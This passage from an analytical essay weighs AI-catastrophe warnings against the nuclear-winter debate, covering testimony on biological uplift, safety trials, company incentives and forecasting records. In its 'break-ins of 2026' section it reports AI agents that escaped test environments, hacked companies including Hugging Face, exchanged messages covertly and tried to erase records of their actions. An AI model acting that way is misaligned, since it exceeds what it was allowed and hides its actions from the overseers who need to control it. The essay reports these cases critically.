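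The council's speaker asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk. According to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was acceptable. That may be a good reason not to train a particular model, but a council deciding how much benefit to give up for safety would want to know whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

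On 30 November Amodei and Altman returned to the subject in essays. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei wanted the government to have the power to halt models too powerful to contain easily. He also asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

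The table shows when anyone could check the more specific warnings.

| Speaker | Date or probability | Stated doubt or condition | When anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, May 2023 | general intelligence in perhaps 50 years | rough guess | 2073, or earlier if it arrives |
| Amodei, July 2023 | AI help with biological attacks in two to three years | a "substantial risk" without safeguards | July 2025 to July 2026 |
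| Bengio, 2023 | loss of control in perhaps as little as five years | "great uncertainty" | from 2028, with no end date |
| Hinton, September 2026 | about a year left to act | "maybe" | no clear date |
| Coxon, October 2026 | loss of control more likely than not | "on the current path" | no clear date |

### Amodei's warning about biological attacks

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes six months of work by Anthropic and biosecurity experts on whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require expert knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google. Amodei reported that existing models could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would be able to fill in all the missing steps "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".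 He wrote that this could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large attack.

At the hearing he left out the condition and the word "could". He said that AI might fill in the missing pieces, "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". He still called it a risk and went on to mention Anthropic's safeguards. Blumenthal, who had read the written statements, made the claim even stronger, saying that witnesses had put some of the most severe biological dangers two years away, perhaps less.

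Amodei called his reasoning a "straightforward extrapolation". By his figures, developers used two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, chip speeds doubled every one to two years, and algorithms became twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over two to three years. But Amodei gave no method in his testimony for converting that growth into skill at biology. For that he relied on Anthropic's study, which he described only "at a very coarse level of detail".

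He had a good reason to keep weapon-making details out of a public document, and he offered senators private briefings. But outsiders could not check the most important step, and the word "straightforward" was too confident. Sagan's testimony had a similar gap on how much smoke there would be.

In February 2026 researchers published a randomised laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices do biological work. The models dated from mid-2025, the start of the period Amodei had warned about, and had no significant effect on the trial's main measure. This is evidence that AI had not by then made novices competent in the laboratory. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, which can go undetected when the work is so difficult that few people succeed with or without help.

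The developers' own decisions give his warning more support. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

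Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The system card's statement concerns well-resourced groups, whereas the 2023 testimony warned about "many more actors". The companies set these thresholds themselves and judged their own models against them.

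The written claim holds up fairly well as a statement of risk, since two leading developers could not rule out the danger at the start of the period. The stronger spoken version remains unsupported, because nobody has shown that AI has enabled many more people to carry out large attacks. The companies added safeguards, so a lack of attacks could mean that the safeguards worked, that the models could not have helped much, or that few people wanted to try.

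No comparable trial of 2026 models without safeguards had appeared by October 2026, so it is still unknown whether such a model would let a novice succeed in the laboratory. Amodei had also warned that people might repurpose powerful open-source models, which they can run without a company monitoring their use.

### The break-ins of 2026

Some direct evidence for warnings about loss of control emerged in July 2026. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mint, they got into dozens of servers, took data and credentials, and exchanged messages through an improvised system. They also tried to erase records of their actions, according to NDTV Profit.

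KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists further cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse broke into a company after a mistake in a test setup gave it internet access. Google disclosed that Gemini had got into three companies, once by guessing passwords, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked. OhmyNews counted 13 disclosed escapes by the end of September, five of them at OpenAI. The total may be higher, because companies choose what to reveal.

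Russell told senators in 2023 that an AI system should be shut down if it breaks into other computers, and three years later several systems broke into other computers. Sagan never had evidence like this, because nobody could watch a small nuclear war to see whether the smoke rose. His closest test was the Kuwait oil fires, which did not match his forecast.

But the break-ins test only part of the argument. In several cases, developers had asked the models to hack something, and the models attacked real targets instead of the intended ones. This is good evidence that agents will cross a boundary while pursuing a task, but weak evidence about whether a more capable system would resist people trying to stop it, or could do so for long. Hinton called the Hugging Face break-in a "little Chernobyl", a comparison that fits it as a warning but exaggerates the damage so far.

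### How the case differs from nuclear winter

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today’s AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, replies that AI is less like a nuclear attack than like the "uncertain and complex cascades" of a nuclear winter. It gives AI-driven disinformation and political polarisation as examples of disruption already under way. The article compares the two dangers, not the people who warned about them, but it raises the problem of long causal chains.

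For a biological attack to happen, someone has to want to carry it out, get past any safeguards, obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory and release the result. For loss of control, developers have to build a system more capable than people, fail to give it the aims they intended, and fail to notice or contain it before it gains enough power to do great harm. A chain of five steps has a 3% chance of being completed if each step has a 50% chance, and a 33% chance if each has an 80% chance. A moderate disagreement about every step can thus change the overall estimate about tenfold.

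Small errors also multiplied in the soot estimates. But scientists understood one step in the nuclear winter chain well, the dimming of sunlight by a known quantity of smoke, and no step in the AI chain rests on such settled physics. The AI steps also depend on each other, since a system able to deceive its testers would probably be better at avoiding containment. And people can intervene between those steps, which they can't do once smoke is in the stratosphere.

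AI researchers can test parts of the chain much more easily than nuclear winter researchers could. They can question a model about weapons, run a laboratory trial or watch agents in a closed network, whereas nuclear winter researchers could not burn a city to measure its soot. But AI models change quickly. Those used in the biology trial were more than half a year old when it appeared in February 2026. Amodei had also told senators that developers could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely.

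The financial interests are much larger than in Sagan's case. His work made him more famous, but three of his co-authors risked their NASA funding, and none of them was selling a product the warning might promote. At the July 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley pressed Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, which the press had reported as $300 million for a stake of at least 10%. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. By the end of the month it was worth about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

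AI companies can benefit from warnings, which can advertise how powerful their products are, and from regulation, which can burden smaller competitors. But delay costs them money, and a government with the power to halt a model could cost Anthropic much more. When Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay training a new model by at least six weeks, the company's shares rose by more than 10%. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) links the rise to the announcement, but The Business Times describes it as a rebound from a fall the week before. The OhmyNews writer suspects that talk of slowing down mainly gives companies time to raise money. These motives do not explain the warnings from Coxon, who gave up his job at Anthropic, or Hinton, who left Google in 2023.

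The policies also differ in scale. Sagan's proposed warhead cuts would have been a very large step to take on a mistaken smoke estimate. Most witnesses in 2023 asked for tests, audits, licences and research. The case for tests and research depends less on the warnings being right, because both would help to check those warnings. The later proposals to ban superintelligence or halt training are closer to Sagan's.

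Some of the policies have little to do with the danger described. Amodei's first recommendation in 2023 was to secure the chip supply and keep America's lead, and in November 2026 he backed three bills to tighten export restrictions. Evidence about biological weapons cannot resolve whether the United States should stay ahead of China, just as climate models could not resolve the argument about deterrence.

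### Crying wolf, and the opposite error

Critics say people who warn of AI catastrophe have raised false alarms. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, argued at a conference in late 2024 that the public was starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing new systems and no catastrophe followed. At the same event, the investor Sarah Guo said people had once feared trains and electricity in the same way. President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax".

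The critics have a stronger case when they cite proposed rules than when they cite failed predictions. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, suggested strict requirements for models trained with at least 10²³ operations, which it thought might threaten human existence if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that level. People also remember that OpenAI delayed its GPT-2 model in 2019 as too dangerous, but OpenAI was worried about misinformation and similar misuse, not the end of the world.

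Defenders reply that hardly any prominent figure predicted a catastrophe by a date that has now passed. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, a range that ends in 2043. Defenders also say that people can ask for precautions without predicting a disaster. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe can want strict rules and still expect things to turn out well.

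Both replies are sound, but they leave legislators with few ways to find out which witnesses are reliable. In the experiments on credibility, confident speakers lost influence only when their audience learned that they had been wrong, and legislators are unlikely to learn this about a witness who gives no date for a prediction.

Some claims also become stronger as others repeat them, as happened with nuclear winter. In September Hinton said that "a lot of the researchers" expected superintelligence within a few years. *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that "most scientists" thought AI smarter than people could arrive in the very near future. It also says that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models for fear of losing control. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over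 safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks, which Amodei said was not a response to any specific concern.

Sanders told critics who call him an alarmist that they were asking the public to trust the billionaires who own AI companies. That is a fair point about who should hold power, but it does not show that his claims are accurate. Some of the billionaires he named, including Altman, have also given similar warnings.

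People can also expect too little of a technology. Russell recalled in his written testimony that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, twelve years before the United States dropped two atomic bombs. In 2023 Marcus told senators that in 20 years people would look back on the AI of the day as unreliable and barely able to plan. Three years later AI agents were carrying out multi-step computer break-ins. His estimate of 50 years for general intelligence could still prove right, but planning improved much sooner than his remark suggested.

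The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, also reported in 2026 that recent results on AI tests suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A senator who had discounted the early dates because most experts were less alarmed would probably have relied on forecasts that were too slow. The finding makes the early dates more plausible, but it does not show that more capable systems would escape control.
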